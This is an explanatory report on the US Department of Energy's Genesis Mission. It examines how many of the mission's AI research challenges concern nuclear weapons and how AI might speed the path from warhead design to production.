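# Nuclear-weapons work in the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission

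## The Genesis Mission and the Scientific American article

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories and also builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. On 12 February 2026 DOE published a list of 26 "challenges" for the mission to take up first. In June the magazine *Scientific American* reported that seven of the 26 concern nuclear weapons and national security, although DOE presents the programme mainly as science. Whether that reading is fair depends on what work the seven challenges involve, and also on facts that a list of topics cannot show, such as who pays for the work and which computers it runs on.

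### What the order requires

Trump opens Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), by comparing the effort in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He credits that project with laying the foundation for DOE and its laboratories. The order's main practical instruction is to build a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The Secretary of Energy must bring together on this platform supercomputers and secure cloud computing, simulation and design tools, equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing, and the scientific data that federal agencies have collected over decades. Researchers would use those data to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that others adapt to particular tasks. The whole platform must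 operate under the government's classification rules.

Trump wants the mission to draw on universities, companies and the national laboratories, as well as "production plants, and national security sites". DOE usually uses "production plant" to mean a place that makes warhead parts, though the order does not define the phrase.

Within 60 days of the signing, the Secretary had to send the White House a list of at least 20 challenges of national importance. The Secretary also had to inventory the available computing power within 90 days and, within 120, pick the first datasets and models and plan how to bring in more. A review of robotic laboratories and production facilities was due after 240 days. By day 270, in August 2026, DOE was to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. The department must also report its progress to the president and revise the list of challenges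 every year. Trump attached no money to any of this, as McKenzie (2025) pointed out the day after the signing in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, so each step depends on what Congress appropriates.

The order names six fields that the challenges must cover:

- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion energy
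- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

Nuclear weapons are not among the six. But the word "including" introduces that list, so DOE could add others, and the White House could add proposals from other agencies.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Wright put Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, in charge of daily operations. Gil still held that role a year later, when he spoke to a reporter from the American Institute of Physics for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The mission's director therefore comes from the science side of the department, while Brandon Williams heads the warhead side as administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration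 (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE.

The mission's best-known goal is to double the "productivity and impact" of the country's science and engineering within ten years. The Department of Energy (DOE) set it in a press release issued the same day as the order, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). In the order itself, Trump promises only to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research. The release gives no baseline or unit of measurement, and the wording of the goal has since changed. At an event hosted by Amazon's cloud-computing arm in June 2026, Gil spoke of doubling the output of the country's "research and development engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). On the first anniversary, the phrase was "scientific productivity and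 impact", in the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). By then DOE had lengthened its list of challenges to 33 and counted 20 federal agencies as participants. *Scientific American* dealt with the original 26 challenges, which Nuclear News, the American Nuclear Society's trade magazine, had summarised in *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

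### Why one department runs both science and warheads

DOE inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body. Three of its 17 laboratories design and assess warheads: Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, which compete over the nuclear design, and Sandia, which concentrates on engineering. NNSA oversees their weapons work and the plants that make warhead parts, and works to stop other states and groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. DOE as a whole employs about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, who work on subjects ranging from particle physics to the electric grid.

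During the Cold War, nuclear-weapons work was as much manufacturing as science. The United States employed more than 100,000 skilled workers to make some 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). It also regularly exploded warheads at a desert site in Nevada to find out whether new designs worked. The last of these tests, Divider, was the country's 1,054th and took place on 23 September 1992. Less than two weeks later, President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear explosions, which few people expected to last, according to *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider* (Hruby, 2022).

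President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and asked DOE for another way to maintain confidence in the weapons. This became stockpile stewardship, which aims to keep warheads safe and reliable through simulation, experiments and inspection, without nuclear test explosions. The Department of Energy (2017) dates the programme to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994. Victor Reis, then an assistant secretary of energy, chaired the small team from the three weapons laboratories that planned it. The team wanted to base confidence on computer models instead of test explosions, and to check those models against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. It estimated the cost at four to five billion dollars a year for ten years, roughly what the testing programme had cost.

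Specialists continuously inspect parts from the stockpile, experimenters measure how weapon materials behave under extreme conditions, and analysts feed both sets of results into simulations. The programme reports to the president every year on the state of the arsenal. A former NNSA chief scientist wrote *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington. It argues that these methods teach more than explosive tests did, because the tests used special instrumented devices, usually in conditions that favoured success, and could show that a design worked but revealed little about how or why.

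Most of those who vouch for stewardship this way have built it or run it. Stewardship faced serious doubt at the start. In 1999 Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, all former senior officials, told the Senate that nobody had yet made the scientific case for doing without nuclear tests over the long term, and the Senate refused to ratify the treaty that would have banned them. They were writing before the laboratories had most of the machines the programme now depends on. Reis and colleagues think the results since then have resolved those doubts.

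Those machines are the main reason a weapons agency matters to a programme about AI. In 1993 the planners reckoned they had ten years to build computers 10,000 times faster than the best of the time, because warheads were ageing and the last people with experience of underground tests were about to retire. They met the target, and by 2016 they had exceeded it by a factor of 200. The effort pushed the computer industry towards machines that run very many processors in parallel, which became the standard design for supercomputers. Much of the physics also has uses outside the weapons programme. Weapons scientists use experiments at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, to learn how matter behaves at very high energies, and astrophysicists use the same kind of data. Scientists can publish much of that work openly.

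The moratorium is voluntary, and the government has kept the ability to resume testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. In autumn 2025, a few weeks before he signed the Genesis order, Trump called for nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that Trump had addressed the Department of War, which does not test warheads, and that in the confusion that followed some listeners thought he meant missiles. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' tests. It used chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) called the experiment non-nuclear.

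Given this history, the AI in DOE's plans looks less exotic. A surrogate model is a fast AI approximation of a slow, detailed simulation. To forecast water supplies, for example, DOE wants surrogates that imitate its climate and land models with a fraction of the computation. A digital twin is a computer model of a real object, plant or process that is kept up to date with data from the original. A twin of a particle accelerator could simulate the whole beam in real time, so tuning the machine would take less time. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps. At an NNSA test facility, for example, an agent could schedule experiments and adjust each one while it runs. These examples come from DOE's list of challenges, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. One of the weapons entries, on moving warhead designs into production, would use surrogates, twins and agents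 together.

### The article and its argument

Scientific American published *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* online in June 2026, and in print as "Let There Be Weapons" (volume 335, number 1, page 118). Sarah Scoles, who wrote it, is a science journalist in Colorado and a contributing editor at the magazine. She had published a book on nuclear weapons, *Countdown*, in 2024. In an article about it, *Science Is the New Nuclear Deterrent* (2024), she described how much of the physics of stars and giant planets also applies to the inside of a warhead.

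Scoles begins by saying that most public descriptions of the mission stress science, much as DOE prefers to talk about supernovas and models of disease rather than the warheads it maintains. She sees "a more martial side" in the 26 challenges, seven of which focus on nuclear weapons and national security. The contrast is one of emphasis, since DOE has been open about the weapons work from the start. Its *Genesis Mission* website carries the line "A National Mission to Accelerate Science Through Artificial Intelligence" but lists national security among the aims directly below it. In its November 2025 launch release, DOE promised AI systems for the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile.

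After raising the alarm, Scoles gives reasons to be less worried. She reports that DOE is a sensible home for a large programme using AI for research because it already has the laboratories and computers, and Genesis would direct them towards one strategic objective instead of leaving them scattered. She adds that AI in weapons work continues a long history of computing.

Scoles then describes the seven challenges. Three involve responding to nuclear or radiological attacks, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs that such material is going missing. The other four concern the arsenal. DOE wants AI to search its archive of old experiments and weapons tests, help run new experiments, speed up safety planning at hazardous plants, and ease the handoff between the groups that design weapons and those that produce them. Scoles writes that "at least for now" the new experimental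 data will not come from nuclear tests, an understandable reservation given Trump's announcement the previous autumn.

She also argues that many of the other 19 have both military and civilian uses. If so, the count of seven understates the mission's connection with national security. She ends with advice from her interviewees that DOE should spend some of the mission's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity, and that nobody should treat AI as an oracle when judging a possible attack.

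According to the article's subtitle, the challenges "tell a different story" from DOE's own, but Scoles's text is milder. Each of her two experts regards either DOE's role as natural or the technology as a continuation of what came before, and neither accuses the department of disguising a weapons programme as science.

### The two experts and Lin's spectrum

One of them is Bahrad Sokhansanj, a senior research scholar at the Institute for Law and AI. He took a doctorate in computational biophysics, held graduate and postdoctoral fellowships at Lawrence Livermore, led a biology research group at Drexel University and later practised as an intellectual property lawyer, according to LawAI's *Bahrad Sokhansanj*. He now works mainly on the law of AI and on its biological risks. In the article, he discusses why DOE has the right equipment and what could go wrong when science speeds up, topics that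 suit his background.

The other, Herbert Lin, is a senior research scholar at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). He has a doctorate in physics from MIT and worked for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990, on defence policy and arms control among other things. According to CISAC's biography page, *Herbert Lin*, he also directed studies of technology policy at the National Research Council for nearly a quarter of a century and served on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from 2016 to 2025. Neither man's biography mentions designing or producing warheads, and neither man speaks for the Genesis Mission.

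The article's main idea comes from Lin, who tells Scoles that "AI is just another way of doing computers." Since computers are used in every part of weapons work, AI will be too, and what matters is how it is used. Lin places the uses on a "stupid-benign spectrum". At one end is a machine that decides to launch an attack, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear about AI and nuclear weapons together. At the other end is an official who runs a grammar checker over a memo on nuclear policy. Everything anyone is seriously planning falls in between. Lin says nobody is proposing to let a machine decide on a launch. The armed forces, the National Security Council and the people who buy weapons do not want it, and even Trump has not suggested it.

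DOE's list supports him on Genesis, since none of the 26 entries concerns the decision to launch. It is Scoles who places the mission's nuclear plans on the scale, "somewhere between bad grammar and the launch codes", and puts the handoff from design to production nearer the frightening end.

The placement on Lin's scale is harder to defend than the scale itself. Lin's two extremes differ in how much damage a mistake by the AI could do, from a harmless misplaced comma to a mistaken launch that could start a war. A tool that gets new warheads into production sooner raises a different issue, because its largest effects would come from working as DOE intends. Someone who thinks the United States needs new warheads quickly would call those effects benign, and an opponent of the modernisation programme would not, even if they agreed about how reliable the software was.

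### What the article's evidence can support

Scoles relies on her reading of DOE's list and on two interviews. She asked DOE headquarters, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore for comment, and none responded. The list is good evidence of the department's intentions because DOE wrote it. Scoles's short summaries of the seven entries match the text.

It is weaker evidence of how large the weapons work is within the whole. DOE gives each challenge about a page regardless of cost, so seven in 26 is a share of topics. The share of money, staff or computing time could be much larger or smaller. Scoles does not examine budgets or awards, although some funding information was available. In March, DOE had opened a $293 million competition for research projects that covered 21 of the challenges. DOE's tally of 297 projects at 369 institutions came too late for her to use.

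NNSA is also missing from the article, although DOE mentions the agency in all seven entries. The omission matters for the contrast between science and weapons because NNSA has its own missions and facilities, and a reader who hears only of "the DOE" cannot tell which part of the department wants what. However, joint teams from DOE's offices and NNSA carry out the challenges under shared governance, according to an April fact sheet (Department of Energy, 2026). The count of seven is also open to dispute, because Scoles counts only the last seven entries on the list and leaves out number 12, which deals with materials for "strategic deterrence".

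## How many of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons

Eight of the 26 challenges depend on NNSA or serve its mission, judging by the wording of DOE's entries. Scientific American counted seven. Five of the eight serve the American arsenal, and the other three deal with nuclear dangers from elsewhere: attacks, other countries' weapons programmes and nuclear material of unknown origin. The revised list that the government announced in July 2026 has six such entries, three of them for the arsenal.

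### The list

Every entry in the Department of Energy's February document has the same four parts. "Challenge" describes a problem, and "AI Solution" describes the tools DOE wants to build. "Justification" explains why DOE should do the work, usually citing its laboratories, data and computers, and "National Impact" lists the benefits it expects. In the entry on the electricity grid, for example, the problem is fast-growing demand from data centres and factories. DOE proposes AI that would speed up planning decisions 20 to 100 times. It says it should do the work because utilities hold the data but avoid risk, while two national laboratories have places to test new systems. It expects cheaper and more reliable power.

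DOE prints the entries without group headings. The table sorts them by field and numbers them in DOE's order. It gives full titles for the eight that involve NNSA, each with a short name in brackets, and abridges the rest:

| Field | Challenges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, construction, biotechnology and minerals | 1 Reenvisioning manufacturing; 2 Reimagining buildings; 3 Scaling biotechnology; 4 Securing critical minerals | 4 |
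| Nuclear energy and cleanup | 5 Delivering nuclear energy; 6 Accelerating fusion energy; 7 Transforming nuclear cleanup | 3 |
| Computing and electronics | 8 Discovering quantum algorithms; 9 Realizing quantum systems; 10 Recentering microelectronics; 11 Securing leadership in data centres | 4 |
| Laboratories, materials and physics | 13 Achieving autonomous laboratories; 14 Designing materials; 15 Enhancing particle accelerators; 16 Unifying physics | 4 |
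| Water, electricity and underground energy | 17 Predicting water supplies; 18 Scaling the grid; 19 Unleashing underground energy | 3 |
| The US nuclear arsenal | 12 Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence (materials); 21 Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research (historic data); 22 Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities (experiments); 23 Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence (design and production); 25 Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise (production safety) | 5 |
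| Nuclear threats from others | 20 Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response (emergency response); 24 Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats (proliferation); 26 Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures (tracing) | 3 |

### Eight entries, not seven

By the simplest test, whether DOE ties the work to NNSA, eight of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons. In the justifications for seven of them, DOE cites the agency's archives, test facilities, secure computers or specialists. The eighth concerns safety at weapons plants. Its justification does not mention NNSA, but DOE describes the problem as policies "no longer compatible with the urgency of NNSA's modernization and production mission". None of the other 18 entries mentions the agency.

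The seven challenges Scoles counts are numbers 20 to 26. She leaves out number 12, which is about materials for what DOE calls the nuclear security enterprise, meaning NNSA's laboratories and plants. Part of that challenge deals with plutonium, and it is at least as close to nuclear weapons as the entry on emergency response, which she includes.

Number 12 is also easy to miss. It is the only one of the eight titles without the word "nuclear", and it is listed well before the other seven, which come last and are in alphabetical order. It starts a separate alphabetical run, followed by autonomous laboratories, materials design, particle accelerators and fundamental physics, so it seems to have been grouped with discovery science. DOE does not explain the order and Scoles does not explain her count, so this is only a guess at what happened.

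DOE's handling of research money supports the count of eight. In March 2026 it presented its $293 million funding competition in a set of slides, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The competition was open to proposals on 17 of the 26 challenges. The nine missing ones are the eight NNSA entries and the one on buildings. According to the slides, NNSA would take up the "security-focused" challenges "through a separate mechanism". DOE does not name those challenges, and the absence of the buildings entry means that an entry could drop out for other reasons. Still, DOE invited proposals on number 14, the civilian materials challenge, and left out number 12. (DOE's later figure of 21 challenges for the same competition seems to include four extra topics, such as cybersecurity for AI-driven research, that are not on the list of 26.)

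Keyword searches of the February document give less accurate counts. A search for "national security" finds ten entries, but five are civilian, such as those on critical minerals and nuclear reactors. It also misses three of NNSA's entries, on materials, historic data and experiments. A search for "deterrence" finds seven entries, all NNSA's, but misses the one about the archive of old weapons tests.

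Counting by laboratory would be even worse, because the weapons laboratories also do a great deal of open science. The Department of Energy's current web page about the challenges features work by all three laboratories, all of it under civilian challenges. Livermore, for instance, is designing proteins that bind to particular metals, which could help recover rare earth elements.

DOE's own categories do not settle how many of the challenges concern nuclear weapons. Its April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026), divides them into energy, discovery science and national security, but does not list the challenges in each category. It puts the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile under national security. DOE's March slides describe the national security category without mentioning the stockpile, and include critical materials and advanced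 manufacturing in it. By that description, at least ten of the 26 challenges would count as national security.

### Five, seven or eight

Five entries make up 19 percent of the list of 26, seven make up 27 percent and eight make up 31 percent. The article's headline is about putting AI to work on nuclear weapons, which best fits the five entries that serve the arsenal. Scoles's phrase in the text, "nuclear weapons and national security", is broader and covers all eight.

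Leaving out number 12 matters more for the narrower claim. Only four of Scoles's seven entries, or 15 percent of the 26 challenges, serve the arsenal, so including number 12 would have strengthened the part of her case that readers are most likely to remember.

The challenges that concern the arsenal and those that concern outside threats overlap somewhat. DOE expects the archive of old tests to help with treaty verification as well as weapons work. The entry on tracing nuclear material draws on records of American nuclear tests, and DOE justifies it partly by the threat of American retaliation. But the archive would mainly serve the people who maintain and design warheads, and tracing would mainly serve investigators after an incident.

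Of the other 18 challenges, nuclear cleanup is the hardest to classify. DOE has about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks, and it estimates the cost of its whole cleanup programme at $540 billion over eight decades. The sites in the entry include Savannah River in South Carolina and Hanford in Washington state, which both made plutonium for warheads during the Cold War. The plants whose data DOE wants to use include the Defense Waste Processing Facility.

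Weapons production created much of this cleanup problem, but solving it would add nothing to the arsenal. DOE's Office of Environmental Management does the work, and the benefits DOE lists are faster cleanup and the reuse of nuclear materials for energy and medicine. A count of the challenges that exist because the United States built nuclear weapons could reasonably include this one, which would bring the total to nine of 26, or 35 percent. It is excluded here because this count covers what the mission does for weapons now.

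### How the titles mislead

None of the 26 titles contains the word "weapon". Several of NNSA's titles could describe civilian nuclear work, and at least one specialist publication read them that way. The day after DOE published the list, Nuclear News gave five examples of what it called "nuclear energy–related" challenges. Two, on reactors and fusion, are about energy, but the other three are NNSA entries, on historic data, experiments and safety at production plants.

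The magazine's summaries obscure much of the difference. The magazine describes the archive as historical information about nuclear science, whereas DOE begins that entry with classified experiments and nuclear weapon tests. For the production plants, it refers to slow "nuclear regulatory processes", which a reader would naturally take to mean the licensing of power reactors. It mentions NNSA when describing the experiments but doesn't explain what the agency does. The magazine knew that the list covered both energy and national security, because its report's headline referred to challenges "for energy and national security", but it seems to have sorted these three by title.

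DOE's announcement had encouraged this reading. *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) gave nine examples from the list, and only one was NNSA's. That was the historic data entry, which the announcement described as digitising "eight decades of nuclear research" to inform decisions on energy and security, without mentioning weapons tests. A reader who saw only the announcement would have concluded that at most one in nine challenges concerned weapons.

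### What the count leaves out

The 26 challenges vary greatly in scope. "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" covers particle collisions, nuclear decays and surveys of the universe, from hundreds of experiments that cost anything from $100,000 to billions of dollars. NNSA's experiments, its handoff from design to production and its safety paperwork each have a separate one-page entry. DOE could have combined those three into one entry, or split fundamental physics into five, without changing the work.

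The count also doesn't show which challenges are most urgent. In the entry on design and production, DOE writes that deterring adversaries "has never been more urgent" but gives no deadline. No entry has a budget, and the only target year in the 26 entries is 2040, for the cleanup. Some entries have numerical goals, such as cutting the time spent on safety planning and documentation by more than half, or accelerating reactor schedules twofold. These goals measure different things, so they don't show which challenge DOE wants to solve first.

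The list shows that DOE chose to make weapons work a visible and sizeable part of the mission's first targets. Trump's order did not require any weapons entries, so the department added them on its own initiative or at the request of others in government.

### The revised list

Kratsios, the science adviser, said in February that he looked forward to adding challenges from other agencies. He announced the expansion on 22 July 2026, with more than 15 agencies taking part, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). An official in his office told reporters that the expansion had been in development "for a number of months", FedScoop reported from the launch event in Washington. An October press release from DOE, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), links to the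 new version of the document.

The revised document from the Department of Energy has 33 entries under five headings. All 18 of the civilian challenges survive, some under new names and with a wider scope. Nine new ones deal with subjects outside NNSA's main work, including childhood cancer, veterans' health, biological threats and space. NNSA's eight entries have become six:

| Entries that rest on NNSA | February 2026 (26 entries) | Revised list (33 entries) |
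|---|---|---|
| Serving the US arsenal | 5 (19%) | 3 (9%) |
| Aimed at threats from others | 3 (12%) | 3 (9%) |
| Total | 8 (31%) | 6 (18%) |

DOE kept all three entries on outside threats and the one on weapon materials. It merged the entry on experiments with the one on design and production. The merged entry also includes part of the old archive entry, the use of historical stockpile information. DOE dropped the entry on safety planning at weapons plants, and no other entry clearly replaces it. It also added "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems", an entry shared with the Department of War that covers both conventional and nuclear weapons.

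So nuclear weapons' share of the list fell by about two fifths, while DOE's stated ambitions for weapons grew in at least one respect. The February entries dealt with weapon design mainly in connection with production. In the revised list, DOE wants AI to help design whole weapon systems. The count also leaves out the microelectronics entry, which now includes weapons work. In February, that entry referred only to "national security applications" in general. DOE now wants to strengthen the nuclear deterrent by speeding up the design, production and certification of critical electronic parts. Including it would bring the number of entries that serve the arsenal to four, or 12 percent of the list.

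The headings, like the titles, are not a reliable guide to which challenges concern nuclear weapons. DOE places the new weapon-design challenge under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats", alongside biological threats and proliferation. In its July announcement, the White House listed it under "Building American Industrial Strength", alongside microelectronics and industrial biology.

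## Speeding the path from warhead design to production

Number 23 on the February list, "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence", is the entry most plainly about new weapons and the one Scoles puts nearer the frightening end of her scale. The Department of Energy (DOE) calls the handoff between the laboratories that design warheads and the plants that make them "slow and inefficient". It wants AI to help deliver new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost", but does not say how small a fraction or which earlier weapon it would compare against. How much AI could save depends on which steps take the most time now.

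### Where the years go

NNSA calls its three weapons laboratories "design agencies" and the four sites that mainly do manufacturing "production agencies". Modernising a warhead usually involves all seven and an eighth site, according to *Fully Incorporating Leading Practices for Agency Reform* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Contractors run every site under federal supervision.

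A warhead programme begins with studies of the options and early designs. In the development stage, the laboratories design and test the technology while the plants work out how to make it. An NNSA office leads, but teams of contractor staff from the laboratories and plants do the technical work, according to GAO's *Assessments of Nuclear Weapon Acquisitions* (2024). Engineers then turn the design into manufacturing processes and design the tools for the production line, a step that NNSA's *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle* (2022) calls production engineering. Finally, the plants build the "first production unit", the first complete weapon fit for the stockpile, and then make the rest.

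Much of the delay comes from repeated design changes. Suppose a laboratory specifies a metal housing that the plant cannot make to the required tolerances. The designers revise the drawing, check that the housing still survives heat and vibration, and send it back for the plant to try again. Each round needs new specifications and approvals. These rounds are more likely when a programme starts with unproven technology, as NNSA's often do. GAO found that, at the start of development, only 12 of the 37 technologies that NNSA's cost office tracked for the B61-12 bomb had reached the agency's minimum readiness level for critical technologies. For the W80-4 warhead, it was 5 of 42.

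Paperwork and caution also slow the work. In 2022 an internal NNSA team interviewed about 250 people, mostly from the agency and its contractors. It found that the design and production agencies had unclear and unbalanced responsibilities, and that staff tried to eliminate risks instead of managing them. Reviews took a lot of time but seldom changed much. The team also thought the laboratories tested too conservatively and pursued perfect designs when adequate ones would do. It attributed this partly to inexperience, since about 40 percent of laboratory staff had worked in the weapons complex for less than five years, according to GAO.

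Warhead programmes are slow even by the standards of large defence projects. The B61-12 programme began in 2008, produced its first bomb in 2021 and its last in 2024. An upgrade to the W88 submarine warhead entered development in 2012 and finished at the end of 2025. In *Remarks at SW21*, a 2026 speech to nuclear-weapons specialists, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, called the B61-12 timeline "unacceptable" and blamed a "stewardship mindset", not the people who did the work.

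### How the proposed system would work

DOE proposes a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a linked set of models covering both the weapon and the plants. It would have three main parts. Surrogate models would predict how a design performs. DOE wants these to be "physics-constrained", with known physical laws built in so that they can't, for example, predict a part that gains energy from nowhere. Digital twins of the production lines would predict whether a plant could make the design, how long that would take and how many parts would fail inspection. AI agents would run both kinds of model and use the results to suggest changes.

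An agent designing the metal housing might try a thicker wall. The surrogate would estimate the effect on strength and weight in seconds, and the production twin would estimate the machining time. If the thicker wall were easier to make but too heavy, the agent would try another shape. In this "closed loop" that DOE proposes, the design and the manufacturing plan would each change in response to the other before anyone cuts metal. At present, designers get much of the manufacturing information only after the plant has tried to make the part.

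People would still approve the decisions, and the system would keep records for auditors, but DOE doesn't specify which decisions need a person's approval. An agent could produce far more design changes than the present teams do. Engineers would lose much of the time saved if they had to check every change, but they might miss a bad assumption from an early round if they checked only the final design. The 2022 finding that most reviews changed little is a reason to have fewer reviews, but it doesn't show which reviews catch the rare serious mistake.

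DOE also wants an "AI-integrated Certification Environment" to replace document-based processes with model-based decisions. Today, when a requirement changes, engineers may have to search separate reports and drawings for everything the change affects. In a shared model, they could trace the requirement to the parts, tests and approvals that depend on it. For this to work, the sites need common data formats and a record of where each piece of data came from, and the system has to run on networks with different classification levels.

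### How much time it could save

The most direct estimate of what better software could do comes from *MIT Capstone Project Final Report*, by four Livermore engineers on a graduate course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thompson, Copitch and colleagues modelled the path from first concept to first production unit, looking at the handoff between Livermore and NNSA's plant in Kansas City. They listed 11 activities, estimated how long each took and how often engineers repeated it, and added up the time. They then compared more than 5,000 combinations of software and working practices.

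The best combination of changes cut the total from 14.1 years to 11.7, or by about a sixth. That was still far from the five years or less that the laboratory's management wanted. Making parts took by far the most time, and most of the changes did not affect it. The numbers are rough because the inputs were the engineers' own estimates and the model assumed that every activity had to wait for the one before.

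DOE's proposal goes further than theirs, because AI that makes a part easier to manufacture could shorten production as well as discussion. But in their results, the choice with the largest effect was who owned the software, because they assumed that shared ownership, or ownership by a higher body, would slow everything down. This is a difficulty for DOE, because a system covering every laboratory and plant would be hard to run without one of those arrangements.

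NNSA has already built one recent weapon faster without any of this. The Pantex plant in Texas finished the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, 13 months after Congress approved the funding and almost a year early. Williams credits managers who told staff to accept more risk to the programme. Arthur Gariety, Sandia's lead engineer for the bomb, said in ASDNews' *B61-13 1st Production Unit Completed Ahead of Schedule* (2025) that the team could not have gone so fast without reusing much of the B61-12's design and especially its qualification data, the evidence that parts are fit for use.

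That speed would be hard to repeat with a weapon without such a close relative, but it supports DOE's idea of keeping design and qualification data in a form that later programmes can use. But software cannot make up for missing factories. Williams himself says the production complex lacks the capability and capacity it needs, and the pace of the next two ballistic-missile warheads depends on how fast NNSA can make plutonium pits.

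### From stewardship to production

DOE published the challenge as NNSA was changing how it described its purpose. In January 2026 Williams told a conference that the agency was "no longer defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and now focused on producing weapons (Salem, 2026, *NNSA shifting to a “culture of urgency” and “production mindset”*). He repeated the point to a House subcommittee on 22 April. In his speech at SW21 he said more bluntly that "the era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over."

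The words "solely" and "primarily" matter because Williams still praises stewardship as the foundation of the weapons programme, and the agency continues to maintain and assess the existing warheads. The measure of success is now finishing new and rebuilt weapons on time and within budget. Williams wants them early enough to influence Russia's and China's decisions.

In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), Williams, the head of NNSA, told the subcommittee that the agency would use Genesis to speed up the discovery, optimisation and manufacture of new materials and "weapons designs". This aim goes beyond moving finished designs to the factory. At SW21, he said that all of NNSA's AI work would from then on go through Genesis.

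Four warheads are at or before the start of production, according to the testimony and the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*:

| Warhead | Missile | Stage planned for fiscal 2027 | First production |
|---|---|---|---|
| W80-4 | Air-launched cruise missile | First production | 2027 |
| W80-5 | Sea-launched cruise missile | Development | Not given; the missile should enter service by 2034 |
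| W87-1 | Sentinel land-based ballistic missile | Development | Early 2030s |
| W93 | Submarine-launched ballistic missile | Start of development | Mid-2030s |

A new design tool would come too late to help much with the W80-4. It could help more with the W93, because that warhead's engineers are only now beginning the long development stage in which laboratories and plants pass designs back and forth.

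DOE's proposal best suits the weapons that NNSA wants to build outside this schedule. In 2025 NNSA set up a Nuclear Deterrence Rapid Capabilities Team to demonstrate new systems within two years and give the military a usable weapon within another two. The team also aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028, Williams said at SW21. It is pursuing concepts that engineers design from the start for quick production, which is the purpose of the closed loop.

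The budget request for fiscal 2027 appears to include three new weapons. In the Arms Control Today article *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, Liang (2026) identifies one as an air-delivered weapon, probably a modern bomb for attacking deep bunkers. The other two may be a warhead known for now as the WXX and a future submarine warhead. Congress has contributed to this shift by instructing NNSA, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to create a rapid-capabilities programme.

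### AI in warhead work before Genesis

NNSA was using AI for its weapons work well before Trump signed the order. In October 2025 David Beck, then the nominee to run NNSA's defence programmes, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers (*Advance Policy Questions for David Beck*) that the agency already used AI, and that the technology could help with discovering materials, optimising designs and advanced manufacturing. Asked which technologies would matter most, he put AI first and said it could give the United States a continued advantage in designing and making nuclear weapons. Beck had not yet joined the agency's leadership and was describing his understanding, so the laboratories' publications are better evidence of what the work involved.

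At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a project called Vidya has brought together machine-learning research for the stockpile since 2019. One of its tools addresses a common problem in simulations that divide a material into a grid of small cells that move with it. When the material swirls, the cells can fold over one another and stop the calculation. Designers used to adjust the settings by hand and restart, sometimes many times. The team trained a neural network to recognise when and where the grid was about to tangle and to loosen it just enough to keep the physics accurate. The laboratory says it also planned a "virtual design assistant" that would automate more of the work by 2030, so that one expert could do more of a design alone.

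A joint team from the three weapons laboratories has also built a system in which AI agents work with a human designer on targets for fusion experiments, the tiny fuel capsules that powerful lasers compress. NNSA's weapons-simulation programme funds the work, which grew out of a Livermore project begun in 2019, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*.

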